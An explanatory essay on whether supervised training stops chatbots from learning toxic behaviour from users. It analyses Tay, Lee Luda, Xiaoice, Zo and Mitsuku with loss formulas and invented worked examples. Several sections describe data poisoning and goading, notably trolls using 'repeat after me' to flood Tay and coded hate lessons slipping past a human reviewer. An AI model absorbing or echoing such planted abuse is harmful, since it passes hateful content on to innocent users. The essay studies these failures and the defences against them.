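# Does supervised training stop deployed AI from learning toxic behaviour from its users?

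## What supervised, unsupervised and online learning mean

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations with people. Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers train the model before they release it, and some keep training it afterwards on its conversations with the public. Those conversations are useful for training because they show how people use the system, but they also include any abuse that users type.

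In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because of its racist and sexist posts. Many commentators and developers concluded that a chatbot should learn under supervision rather than freely from its users. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what "supervision" means. In machine learning, supervised training uses examples that come with a stated right answer, while in ordinary speech supervision means that somebody is watching. Writers on Tay have used the word in both senses, and some have added the idea that a system should not change while the public is talking to it.

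### The claim and its variants

*Garbage In, Flaming Dumpster Fire Out*, a post from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, comes closest to the technical vocabulary. It describes "unsupervised learning" as a technique that lets digital assistants become more human through contact with real people, and presents Tay as a warning about relying on it. Microsoft had not built Tay's algorithms to exclude trolls (users who deliberately give a system abusive messages or false feedback), so obscene input led to obscene output. The post recommends limits on what the system may do and, above all, human judgement.

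Britta Guldmann, a conversational AI specialist at Artificial Solutions, used similar terms in 2022 when she told the news site Verdict that she was "not confident that these models should operate unsupervised". She was concerned about companies that scrape training data without cleaning or reviewing it, and she wanted humans to check the data.

Other accounts give different causes for the same failure. A second post from the Harvard institute, *Tay*, points to a missing filter, since Microsoft did not seem to screen tweets before training on them. The entry *Microsoft Tay* in an AI textbook's glossary warns against "unrestricted learning from human behaviour". Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, describes Tay as an experiment in "real-time machine learning", which draws attention to the speed of the updates. *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, in Popular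 Science, blames "poor training". In it, Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, proposes teaching a system values beforehand by scoring socially appropriate behaviour in stories and rewarding the system for matching it. The Future of Life Institute, in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), complains that the press looked mostly at the people who talked to Tay and hardly at the people who designed it.

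Together, these remarks support a stronger argument for supervised training than any commentator makes alone. A chatbot that trains on whatever people write to it gives each of them some control over what it will write later. Most users will never use that control deliberately, but trolls will, and they can keep doing so all day. Word filters are a poor defence. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher with his own Twitter bot, told Popular Science that no finite list of banned keywords would solve the problem. Supervised training would remove users' control, because the model would learn only from examples to which somebody has attached a right answer. An abusive message without such an answer would not change the model.

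This argument assumes that the person who attaches the answer has good judgement and good intentions, but the technical meaning of "supervised" guarantees neither. There is also some doubt about the main example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) listed "learning" among the terms that people were applying to Tay somewhat inappropriately.

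### Training with and without labels

Supervised learning starts from examples that each pair an input with the output that should go with it. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* defines the task as predicting the output for a new input from a collection of such pairs. It calls the output the "target", though many writers say "label". In a spam filter, the input is an e-mail and the label is "spam" or "not spam". Wolfram's *Machine Learning Paradigms* calls a task supervised if the training data are input–output pairs. Neither definition requires the outputs to be good, so a file of ten thousand insults, each paired with the message that provoked it, would satisfy both.

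Unsupervised learning uses data that nobody has labelled. A typical task is sorting customers into groups with similar habits without defining the groups in advance. In the debate about chatbots, "unsupervised" usually means, more loosely, learning directly from what users write.

Most language models are first trained by self-supervised learning, which falls between supervised and unsupervised learning. In self-supervised learning, the targets come from the data itself. For example, a program takes a sentence from a web page, hides everything after the fourth word, and trains the model to predict the fifth. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to make this product high for real text. The first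 and largest stage of this training, on general text, is called pre-training.

Self-supervised learning matters for the claim because chatbots that learn from users' messages usually learn this way. The chatbot's last remark is the input, the user's reply is the target, and the model learns to write what the user wrote. People call this unsupervised because no one added separate labels, but the model is still trained to match targets, including some written by trolls.

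Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pre-training and changes only the data, which now consists of carefully written answers to questions. Changing the examples alone can therefore turn a model that continues a text at random length into one that answers politely.

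Some qualities of a good reply, such as tone, are hard to specify in advance, so developers often collect judgments of replies the model has already produced. A reward model is trained on these judgments to score new replies. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the common formula, in which the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B equals A's score divided by the sum of both scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the reward model in effect predicts that people will choose A in 75% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. This is also supervised learning, with a pair of replies as the input and the preferred one as the label.

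Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune the language model to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates many replies, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. People don't write target text for this last step, but their preferences guide it through the reward model. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what the developers want, so too much training on it can make the replies worse.

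The verdicts can also come from the public, as user feedback. Users can rate a reply explicitly, such as with a thumbs-up button, or their verdict can be inferred from what they write next.

Online learning means that the developer updates the model continually while people are using it. In batch training, the developer collects data first and retrains the model later, which leaves time to inspect the data and test the new model before its release.

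### Four separate choices

The developer of a chatbot that learns after release has to make four independent decisions: what text the model will learn to produce, who supplies the signal that this text is good, whether anyone checks that signal, and when the model changes.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a study by Meta researchers, distinguishes symmetric conversations, in which both sides do much the same thing, from asymmetric ones. In a symmetric conversation, the human's messages can serve directly as the training target, a method that had brought large gains in LIGHT, an earlier dialogue system. This makes no sense when people give the chatbot instructions, because they don't want it to give instructions back. The natural target is then the chatbot's own reply, provided that some signal separates good replies from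 bad ones.

That signal may come from users, paid annotators or another model. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers can collect preference labels from people or by prompting a language model. The reward model trains on both kinds of label in the same way, and the training procedure does not record the labeller's motives.

Checking is a separate step that a developer can add to any of these arrangements or leave out. In human review, a person looks at a piece of data or a proposed change before the system learns from it, as the makers of the chatbot Mitsuku did. A cheaper check is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe and can filter training data or block replies. Data can be labelled without being checked, as when a troll gives a thumbs-up that nobody reviews.

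*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences gathered in advance, from online RLHF, which keeps collecting preferences during training. Both use a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. "Online" here refers to how the data is gathered, and need not mean that the public is talking to the model as it changes. Batch training leaves time to inspect the data before the model learns from it, but doesn't ensure that anyone does. For example, a company that retrains its chatbot every night on votes no one has read is still doing batch training.

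The critics of Tay recommended different things. Riedl wanted the signal to come from stories, Guldmann wanted a person to look at the data, and a classifier would address the complaint about missing filters without involving a person. A developer could follow any one of these recommendations, ignore the rest, and still truthfully say that the chatbot was no longer learning unsupervised.

### One formula for several kinds of learning

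A single expression covers most of the schemes at issue:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

L is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Each example i has an input xᵢ, usually the conversation so far, and a target yᵢ, the text the model should learn to produce. p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model currently gives that text after that input. Its negative logarithm is a penalty that grows as the probability falls: about 0.1 if the model gave the target a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. The weight wᵢ determines how much the example counts. An example with weight 2 has the same effect as two copies with weight 1, and an example with weight 0 drops out of the sum.

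When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, as stated in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025). *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses a form that weights replies with positive rewards in proportion to those rewards and gives replies with negative rewards no weight. It treats ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which all the positive rewards equal 1. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes another weighting, which gives more weight to preferred outputs and keeps the weights within fixed limits.

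The schemes for learning from the public differ only in what they put in for y and w:

- A chatbot that imitates its users has the user's text as y, with a weight of 1 throughout.
- A chatbot that learns from votes has its own earlier reply as y, with a weight that depends on the vote.
- Under human review, y may be either kind of text, and w is 1 if the reviewer approved the item and 0 if not.

The formula has no term for whether y is true, kind or fit to publish, so those judgements have to enter through the choice of y and w. The original claim is partly correct, because a troll's message with weight 0 has no effect on the model through this loss. However, someone has to set that weight to 0, since calling the training "supervised" does not do so.

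Negative verdicts need separate treatment because the logarithm has no lower limit. Giving a reply with a thumbs-down a weight of −1 trains the model to make it less likely. The example then contributes log p to the loss, where p is the reply's probability. This is about −7 when p is one in a thousand and about −14 when it is one in a million, so training can always lower the loss by reducing p further, long after the reply has in practice disappeared. Le Roux and colleagues call this effect a destructive force on the model's parameters and warn that without safeguards it leads to degenerate behaviour.

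The simplest remedy is to discard the negative examples, but then the model learns nothing from them. Le Roux and colleagues instead shrink the effect of a bad reply toward zero as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Xu and colleagues use the Cringe loss. For each token of a bad reply, it draws an alternative from the model's own likely continuations and trains the model to give that alternative the higher probability. Both methods modify the loss beyond changing the sign of a weight.

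### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 exchanges with the public, each with one user message and one reply, and 300 of them are with trolls. The example is invented, but the proportion is similar to what Xu and colleagues found in public conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, where about 30% of the people either tried to trick the system or sent it toxic messages. Paid raters judged 23.0% of the human messages in those people's conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the others. They judged 2.4% of the chatbot's own messages inappropriate in the trolls' conversations and 0.59% in the others.

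Applying these rates to the invented exchanges and rounding gives 69 harmful messages from the trolls and 35 from the other 700 users (taking 4.8% as 5%), or 104 in all. The chatbot sends 7 harmful replies to trolls and 4 to everyone else, or 11 in all.

We make three further assumptions. Everyone votes on the reply they receive. Ordinary users give every harmless reply a thumbs-up and every harmful one a thumbs-down, and trolls do the opposite. The human reviewer reads users' messages, misses one in twenty harmful messages, and never rejects a harmless one. A thumbs-up or an approval gives a weight of 1, and anything else gives a weight of 0.

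| Scheme | Target text | Items with weight 1 | Harmful items among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating users | User's message | 1,000 | 104 |
| Learning from votes | Chatbot's own reply | 703 | 7 |
| Human review | User's message, if approved | 901 | 5 |

All three rows are training on input–output pairs, and on Wolfram's test all three are supervised.

The number of harmful items falls from 104 to 7 mostly because this chatbot writes harmful messages much less often than its users do. If the developer had trained on all of the chatbot's replies and ignored the votes, only 11 harmful items would have got through. The votes reduce that to 7, but the trolls' votes also remove 293 harmless replies, so the harmful share of the training data only falls from 1.1% to 1.0%.

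The result depends on how easily the trolls can get harmful replies from the chatbot. Suppose they find a line of questioning that draws one a fifth of the time. They now receive 60 harmful replies and approve every one. Harmful text makes up 60 of the 756 replies with weight 1, or 7.9%. Training on all the replies without votes would have given 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%, so the labels make the training data worse. However, the assumption about the trolls' votes is harsh. Xu and colleagues thought that much of the feedback in their adversarial conversations was probably genuine, and if the invented trolls also voted honestly, no harmful reply would keep its weight.

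The results of human review also depend heavily on the reviewer's error rate. A tired reviewer who misses one harmful message in four lets through 26, compared with 5 for a careful reviewer. If the careful reviewer read the chatbot's replies instead of the users' messages, the expected number missed would fall to about 0.5, because there are so few harmful replies.

These counts are the same whether the model changes after each exchange or once a month, but the timing affects the next thousand exchanges. With online updates, the trolls are soon talking to a model that their earlier messages have altered, and they can see which messages worked. With batch training, the 104 harmful messages stay in a file for a while, so someone has time to look for them, though they may not.

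Unlike a filter, a rule of approval excludes material that nobody has read. If the careful reviewer has time for only 200 of the 1,000 messages, about 21 of those will be harmful and the reviewer will approve one by mistake. The other 800, both friendly and abusive, stay at weight 0, so the chatbot learns from fewer than a fifth of its conversations.

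## Tay and Lee Luda: chatbots built from what people wrote

Most commentators who called for supervised training had Microsoft's Tay in mind, although the company disclosed little about how the chatbot worked. Any reconstruction has to rely on the Tay website, a few statements to the press, an apology by Microsoft's head of research and what reporters saw on Twitter. The data behind Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that ran into similar trouble in 2021, is better documented because a government regulator investigated the company that made it.

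### How Microsoft built Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services GroupMe and Kik. Its research group and Bing search team had designed the chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to the Tay website, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, Tay's main source was anonymised public data that the developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff, including improvisational comedians, supplied further material. On launch day, Fortune (2016) noted that Microsoft had not given details of the AI techniques behind Tay.

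By its own account, the company had checked Tay's original data. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology published two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, said the developers had also built in a lot of filtering, run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the chatbot under a variety of conditions. Some of this work was visible in Tay's replies, as Ars Technica reported. Tay gave safe, canned answers on certain sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police.

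A lack of filters is therefore too simple an explanation for the failure. But Lee did not say whether any filter applied to the tweets that Tay received after the launch. A developer can clean the original data and block some replies, and still let a system learn from incoming messages that nobody has screened.

Microsoft advertised Tay as a chatbot that would learn. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the website's promise that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", which was supposed to make the experience more personal for each user. Lee wrote that the company had expected the AI to improve with more interaction, and so had chosen a platform as large as Twitter.

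### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay soon had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). It also attracted trolls. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, traced their campaign to users of the anonymous message boards 4chan and 8chan, and Lee called it a coordinated attack by a subset of people. Tay began to post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages, some about real people. In one tweet, it called the game developer Zoe Quinn, already a target of online harassment, a "whore", according to a second report in Fortune (2016).

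Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and deleted many of the offensive tweets. It also blocked users who had provoked them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test. The chatbot tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, got stuck in a loop and went offline again.

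The AI expert Azeem Azhar thought human intervention could have prevented the worst of Tay's behaviour. In remarks quoted by Fortune, he suggested that Microsoft could have drawn up a list of banned terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had people moderate Tay for the first few days, even if that slowed its answers. A rough calculation suggests that human moderation was feasible. Tay posted about 6,000 tweets an hour, and someone who reads one every five seconds gets through 720 an hour, so nine people reading without a break could have kept up. That would have been a modest expense for Microsoft, but it would be much harder to do for a chatbot with millions of users.

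Azhar's moderators would have checked what Tay published rather than what it learned. This safeguard works whatever the source of an offensive reply, but it would not have corrected the system that produced the replies, so the moderators would have had to keep checking for as long as Tay kept producing them.

### Replies that users dictated and replies that they did not

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever the user wrote next. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that a search of Tay's tweets found many of the nastiest were copied this way. Walker (2016), writing for the magazine Reason, called the function a poorly conceived piece of programming and treated it separately from Tay's ability to learn. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay somehow acquired it.

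A repeat function can copy a user's message to its output without the program learning anything. If Tay's repeat function worked this way, supervised training would not have prevented the dictated tweets. Microsoft would have had to remove the function or filter its output.

Other offensive replies are harder to dismiss. The Guardian found an otherwise unremarkable conversation in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge also found a hostile tweet about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, that nobody had asked Tay to repeat. Reporters called such replies "unprompted", meaning that no user had dictated the words, but users had still prompted them by asking a question or mentioning a name.

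The reports do not estimate how many of the 96,000 tweets were of each kind, or how many were offensive. People shared the screenshots they found most shocking, so the screenshots are a poor guide to the proportions.

### The dispute over what Tay learned

Microsoft gave differing explanations. In a statement to Business Insider, which The Verge added to its article, the company said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and that they reflected how some people were interacting with Tay. This implies that learning contributed to the failure. In another statement, which the German broadcaster DW published, Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". That explanation would also fit a chatbot that had learned nothing, since people can misuse a repeat function on a system that never changes. Lee's apology did not resolve the matter, because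 he wrote only of a "vulnerability" and a "critical oversight" without identifying either.

There are at least four ways in which Tay could have come to produce an offensive reply that nobody dictated:

- The reply, or the material for it, was already in the public data that Microsoft used before the launch, and the cleaning had missed it.
- Tay stored phrases from users and reused them with other people. The website Ftrain described Tay this way, as a program that copied bits of input into a database of stock phrases and rearranged them. Snopes gave a similar account.
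- Microsoft's software retrained a model on incoming tweets while Tay was running.
- Tay adapted to the conversation it was in, picking up the tone of the user it was talking to, and carried nothing over to anybody else.

Only stored phrases and retraining would let one user's abuse reach another user. Of these two, the weighted loss describes only retraining, which adjusts a model to make chosen texts more probable. Retraining would probably have been self-supervised, with the users' tweets as targets. A store of phrases can work without a trained model, so a developer could not fix it by changing the training method, but a person could still check each phrase before the program kept it.

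The public evidence narrows these possibilities only a little. The Gervais reply came in a conversation that was not abusive, so Tay is unlikely to have been echoing that user's tone, but the reply could still have come from the original data or from other users. The Verge noted that within 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also said it loved feminism. A system that mixed phrases from many people would produce contradictions like these, but so would a model trained on the same mixture. The contradictions could also have come from the pre-launch public data, which presumably contained both views.

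Even Microsoft's promises about learning are ambiguous. The website linked Tay's growing intelligence to personalisation, and the Tay developer whom Walker quotes told BuzzFeed that Tay would get better at speaking to "you". Both statements could describe a chatbot that remembers facts about each user but doesn't change how it responds to others.

Microsoft never published Tay's learning algorithm, so outsiders don't know how much Tay learned from its users or whether "unsupervised learning" is the right description. The company could presumably find out from its records, for instance by tracing the Gervais sentence back to its source.

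Security researchers have nevertheless come to treat Tay as a standard example of data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in the data a system learns from. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (October 2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a guide to attacks on machine learning that Microsoft produced with the research organisation MITRE and others. The guide's entry on Tay, which Hack Liberty reproduces, attributes the failure to poisoned training data. According to a later MITRE entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, the attackers used "repeat after me" to fill Tay's dataset with abuse, and Tay then began to repeat the abuse to innocent users without being told to.

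This explanation is plausible and would connect the dictated tweets with the others. Microsoft's involvement in the 2020 guide gives it some weight, since the company knew how Tay worked. However, the only source listed in the 2020 entry is Lee's apology, which contains nothing about poisoned training data. The explanation has continued to spread. In July 2026, INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, presented Tay as one of four examples of data poisoning, and as evidence that live interaction with users can rapidly redirect a model's behaviour. Tay's behaviour did deteriorate in public within hours, but this explanation for it is still an inference.

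### Xiaoice and Zo

Microsoft had some reason to expect a better result. It had run a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, in China since 2014, and Lee wrote that the "great experience" with it had led the company to try the idea in a very different culture. He said Xiaoice had about 40 million users, while Silicon UK reported 40 million conversations without incident.

Microsoft did not publish enough about Xiaoice or Tay to show that they learned from users in the same way. If they did, Xiaoice's record would suggest that the method becomes dangerous mainly when many people set out to exploit it, but the chatbots' circumstances also differed in other ways. Vanian suggested that censorship of the Chinese internet might have kept Xiaoice clean. Censorship could have removed abusive material before it reached the chatbot, and it could also have made embarrassing replies less likely to become news.

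People may also have used the two chatbots differently. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that young Chinese people often turned to Xiaoice when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. A chatbot that people mostly confide in receives different text from one that strangers are competing to corrupt. Xiaoice's record could therefore reflect a safer design, gentler users, heavier censorship or some combination of these.

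Microsoft tried another remedy with Tay's successor, Zo, which it released in December 2016. It programmed Zo to steer away from subjects such as politics and religion, but in July 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent". A chatbot can avoid a topic only if it recognises it, so a rule that catches most conversations about religion will still miss some, and the underlying system can still produce offensive sentences when that happens. We cannot tell from Zo whether supervised training would have done better, because Microsoft's restriction applied to what the chatbot would discuss rather than to how it learned.

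### Lee Luda and the private messages

Lee Luda, also written Iruda, was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old college student. Its developer, Scatter Lab, offered it on Facebook Messenger, where it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. By early January 2021, people were complaining about its vulgar and discriminatory language. According to *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the case, its replies included racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Members of online forums also traded advice on how to draw sexual remarks from it. Scatter Lab suspended the service that month.

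South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January. It established that Scatter Lab had built Luda from private conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's popular messaging app. The company had obtained the messages through two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love, and it used them in two ways:

- It trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people.
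- It put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of responses, and programmed Luda to answer by selecting one of them.

Luda therefore answered each user with a message that a real woman had once written to somebody else, rather than composing a sentence word by word as a generative language model does.

In April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, or about $92,900, for eight violations of the country's privacy law. Users of the two apps had agreed to terms that mentioned "new service development", but the commission decided that nobody could have known from this phrase that their messages would go into a chatbot. Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted names, telephone numbers and addresses in the training data. It had also posted AI models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, together with 1,431 messages that revealed names and places. Users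 later sued the company. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court ruled in June 2025, and the case is under appeal.

These proceedings concerned privacy. The commission's findings are good evidence of how Scatter Lab built Luda, but they don't explain why particular replies were offensive.

### Toxicity without live updates

Luda's design offers a possible explanation for its toxic replies that does not involve learning from its own users. The messages in its response database came from KakaoTalk conversations that Scatter Lab had collected through other apps. The Future of Privacy Forum describes no process for adding users' remarks to the database. If the database contained a hateful sentence, Luda could send it to a polite user on the first day, without any update to the system.

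This could happen in two ways. Some private messages are hateful in themselves, because people write things to friends and partners that they would never publish. Others become hateful when Luda reuses them in a different context. Suppose a woman once wrote "I can't stand them" about her noisy neighbours, and Luda selects this message when a user asks about an ethnic minority. The original was harmless and a reviewer would have had no reason to reject it, but as an answer to that question it is racist. Human review of the database would have helped mainly with the first kind of message.

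Even the first problem would have taken a lot of work to solve by hand. At five seconds per message, reading 100 million messages takes about 139,000 hours, or roughly 70 years of full-time work for one person. If only one message in 10,000 were hateful, the database would contain 10,000 hateful replies. A safety classifier could search the database much faster but could miss some of them. Scatter Lab could also have used a far smaller database and had somebody read all of it, but the chatbot would have been less varied.

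What Luda said is not enough to show that its training was unsupervised. A system that selects replies usually learns which reply fits by training on past conversations as inputs and the messages that followed as targets. If Scatter Lab trained Luda this way, the training meets Wolfram's test for supervised learning, even if nobody judged whether the messages were fit for a chatbot to send.

Users who deliberately steered Luda towards sex or prejudice made it more likely to select an offensive message, and the complaints do not show how often it sent such messages in ordinary conversations. But even when provoked, Luda could only choose messages that were already in its database. The case is therefore strong evidence that copying people's text can make a chatbot toxic without live updating, but weak evidence about how often that happens.

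When Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in 2022, the chatbot used a language model to compose its replies instead of sending real people's messages, and the company added software to detect abusive conversations. Luda could no longer copy a private sentence word for word from a database. But a language model can still learn prejudice from its training text, which is presumably one reason for the additional safeguards. Because Scatter Lab made these changes together, any improvement in Luda's behaviour cannot be credited to either one alone.

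### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of supervision, a developer would need two copies of the same chatbot with similar users, including similar numbers of trolls. One copy would learn from everything people wrote, and the other only from examples someone had approved. The developer would then ask both copies the same questions and count the toxic replies. It would also have to switch off functions such as "repeat after me", or count their output separately, so that dictated text was not mistaken for learned behaviour.

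Neither Microsoft nor Scatter Lab compared its chatbot with a supervised version of the same bot. Xiaoice can't serve as the supervised version of Tay, because its users and surroundings were different and Microsoft did not report that people approved what it learned. The relaunched Luda differed from the original in too many ways to provide the comparison either. The two failures are good evidence of a hazard in building chatbots from what people write, whether the text arrives live or comes from an archive, but they don't show how much of that hazard supervision would have removed.

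## Mitsuku: a person approves what the chatbot keeps

Mitsuku, now called Kuki, is a chatbot for general conversation. Steve Worswick created it with software from Pandorabots, whose subsidiary ICONIQ now owns it. It has won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like chatbot, five times. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* presents Mitsuku as free of Tay's weakness, because a person must approve anything a user teaches it before the material reaches other users.

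### Hand-written replies and a separate memory for each user

Mitsuku, like the first version of Lee Luda, mostly looks up its replies. According to ICONIQ's *About Kuki’s Design and Technical Implementation*, people write them by hand in Artificial Intelligence Markup Language (AIML), a scripting language that pairs patterns with replies. The program sends the reply whose pattern matches the user's message. Mitsuku has millions of these replies, and the company says it has vetted them. Statistical models and machine learning help analyse the message, but they don't write the answer. ICONIQ has also tested replies from deep learning models, but only in closed trials.

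A pattern can contain wild cards, which are slots that accept different words. *How Human Can You Make a Chatbot?* (Link, 2020) reports an example from Travis Nelson, head of product and design at Pandorabots. In the sentence "I like tea", "I like" is the fixed core and "tea" fills the wild card. The program saves "tea", so if the user later asks "What do I like?", it can answer "You like tea".

This is learning in the everyday sense, but it only changes what the program has stored about one person. ICONIQ calls it learning "locally". Pandorabots' chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that "a human supervisor has to approve the new knowledge" before the program keeps it for all users.

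Very little of this is supervised learning. AIML's patterns and replies form input–output pairs, but people write them, and the program looks up replies rather than using a model trained to predict them. The supervisor's approval has the same role as the weights of 0 and 1 in the loss formula, although Mitsuku has no loss to reduce.

### How a malicious lesson fails

Suppose a troll writes to Mitsuku, "Nurses are thieves." This invented example simplifies a process that Kunze and ICONIQ describe only in outline.

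If a troll tells Mitsuku "Nurses are thieves", the message matches the pattern "X are Y", and the program saves the statement in the troll's own file. If the troll then asks "What are nurses?", the program may answer "You told me that nurses are thieves", which the troll can screenshot. But when a nurse asks the same question from her own account, her file contains nothing about nurses, so the program sends a reply its developers wrote.

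The troll's statement may also join a list of candidates for the shared store. The supervisor reads it there and rejects it, so the shared replies don't change. Sending the statement 500 times would only make the list longer, whereas in a system that trains on every message, 500 copies would have 500 times the weight of one.

A supervisor is more likely to approve a toxic lesson if its meaning is less obvious. For example, neo-Nazis use 88 as code for "Heil Hitler". A supervisor who doesn't know this might approve the lesson that 88 is the best number, and Mitsuku could then repeat it to anyone who asks.

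### The developers' evidence

Kunze told Quartz that trolls had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt Mitsuku, and that these safeguards had stopped them. She was in a position to know, but she also had a product to sell, and she gave no dates or numbers. Her claim is hard to check because a failed attack leaves little evidence for outsiders to find. It is plausible, though, because after Tay, a successful attack on a prize-winning chatbot would probably have made the news.

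Mitsuku seems to receive plenty of abuse. Experience Magazine, which interviewed Worswick, reported that around 30% of inputs contain abusive messages, swearing or sex talk. The magazine did not explain where the figure came from, and swearing is not always abuse. But Mitsuku has exchanged over a billion messages with about 25 million people, by ICONIQ's count, so even a much lower share would be a lot of hostile text. Mitsuku's clean record is therefore unlikely to be due to gentle users, which is one possible explanation for Xiaoice's.

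Worswick also tried to reduce the abuse itself. He first had Mitsuku respond patiently, which he found only encouraged bullies. He then gave offenders five warnings, each with a siren, before banning them for a few days. The bans worked, but visits to his site and its advertising revenue fell. Finally, he wrote retorts. If a user says "You are ugly", Mitsuku can reply "Your face would make an onion cry." Worswick says that abusers became friendlier once the chatbot answered back.

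The retorts are mild insults, and a person wrote them on purpose. A person who writes a chatbot's replies may want them to be rude.

### An outside test of the replies

An outside test of Kuki's replies does not support ICONIQ's claim that "imperviousness to toxicity" is one of the advantages of its method. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) compared Kuki with four language models (DialoGPT, GPT-2 and two early versions of BlenderBot). Each system received 180 inputs of each of four kinds, and three automatic tools checked the replies: a list of offensive words, a safety classifier and Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity.

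| Kind of input | Kuki's replies flagged by at least one tool | Kuki's replies flagged by all three | Range for the other four systems, at least one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | 6.1% | 0% | 1.1–12.8% |
| Twitter messages | 9.4% | 1.1% | 11.1–16.7% |
| Abusive messages | 26.7% | 2.2% | 18.9–44.4% |
| Attempts to goad a chatbot | 9.4% | 1.1% | 19.4–36.1% |

Kuki did better than all four models on Twitter messages and on attempts to goad it, but it still gave some toxic replies. All three tools flagged only eight of its 720 replies. Dinan and colleagues noticed that in such cases Kuki had often repeated all or part of the user's message. A wild card that copies the user's words into the reply would cause this. The supervisor can't prevent it, because the words go straight back to the user and never enter the shared store.

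The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the safety classifier found only about half of the unsafe messages in a set of 500 labelled examples, and about 30% of the messages it flagged were safe. One Kuki reply it flagged began "Typical human that always blames someone else when things go wrong", which is rude rather than hateful.

Kuki did worse in a second test. The researchers sent the chatbots 510 prejudiced statements about social groups, such as "Women are unintelligent", and a classifier that takes the conversation into account marked 75% of Kuki's replies as offensive, compared with 22% and 25% for the two versions of BlenderBot. The test used the classifier's verdict as a sign that the chatbot had agreed with the statement. Three of the researchers checked 75 of the replies by hand and thought agreement was a poor measure of whether a reply was appropriate.

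Still, the result suggests that a scripted reply, like one of Lee Luda's recycled messages, can be offensive depending on what the user has just said. "That's interesting" is harmless after most messages, but it sounds like approval after a racist remark.

Outsiders have not tested the approval rule. Dinan and colleagues collected replies to fixed inputs and did not try to teach Kuki anything that it might repeat to other users. To test the rule, researchers would have to try to teach Kuki malicious replies from some accounts and check whether it gives them to others.

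### Two differences from Tay

Even if Kunze is right about every attack, it is hard to say which part of the design deserves the credit. Mitsuku has human review and Tay, as far as anyone knows, did not. But Mitsuku also has hand-written replies, while Tay's came at least partly from public data. Two other chatbots would help to separate these effects:

- The first has Mitsuku's hand-written replies but no supervisor, so users' lessons go directly into the shared store. Trolls could spoil the answers to the questions they thought of, but the millions of other replies would stay as their authors wrote them.
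- The second has a supervisor but uses a language model, which trains only on the messages that the supervisor approves. The model could still combine harmless phrases into an offensive sentence that the supervisor never saw.

Mitsuku's bans and retorts may have helped too, so without chatbots like these for comparison, we can't tell from its record how much human review contributes on its own. The record is even weaker evidence for supervised learning, because Mitsuku doesn't get its replies that way.

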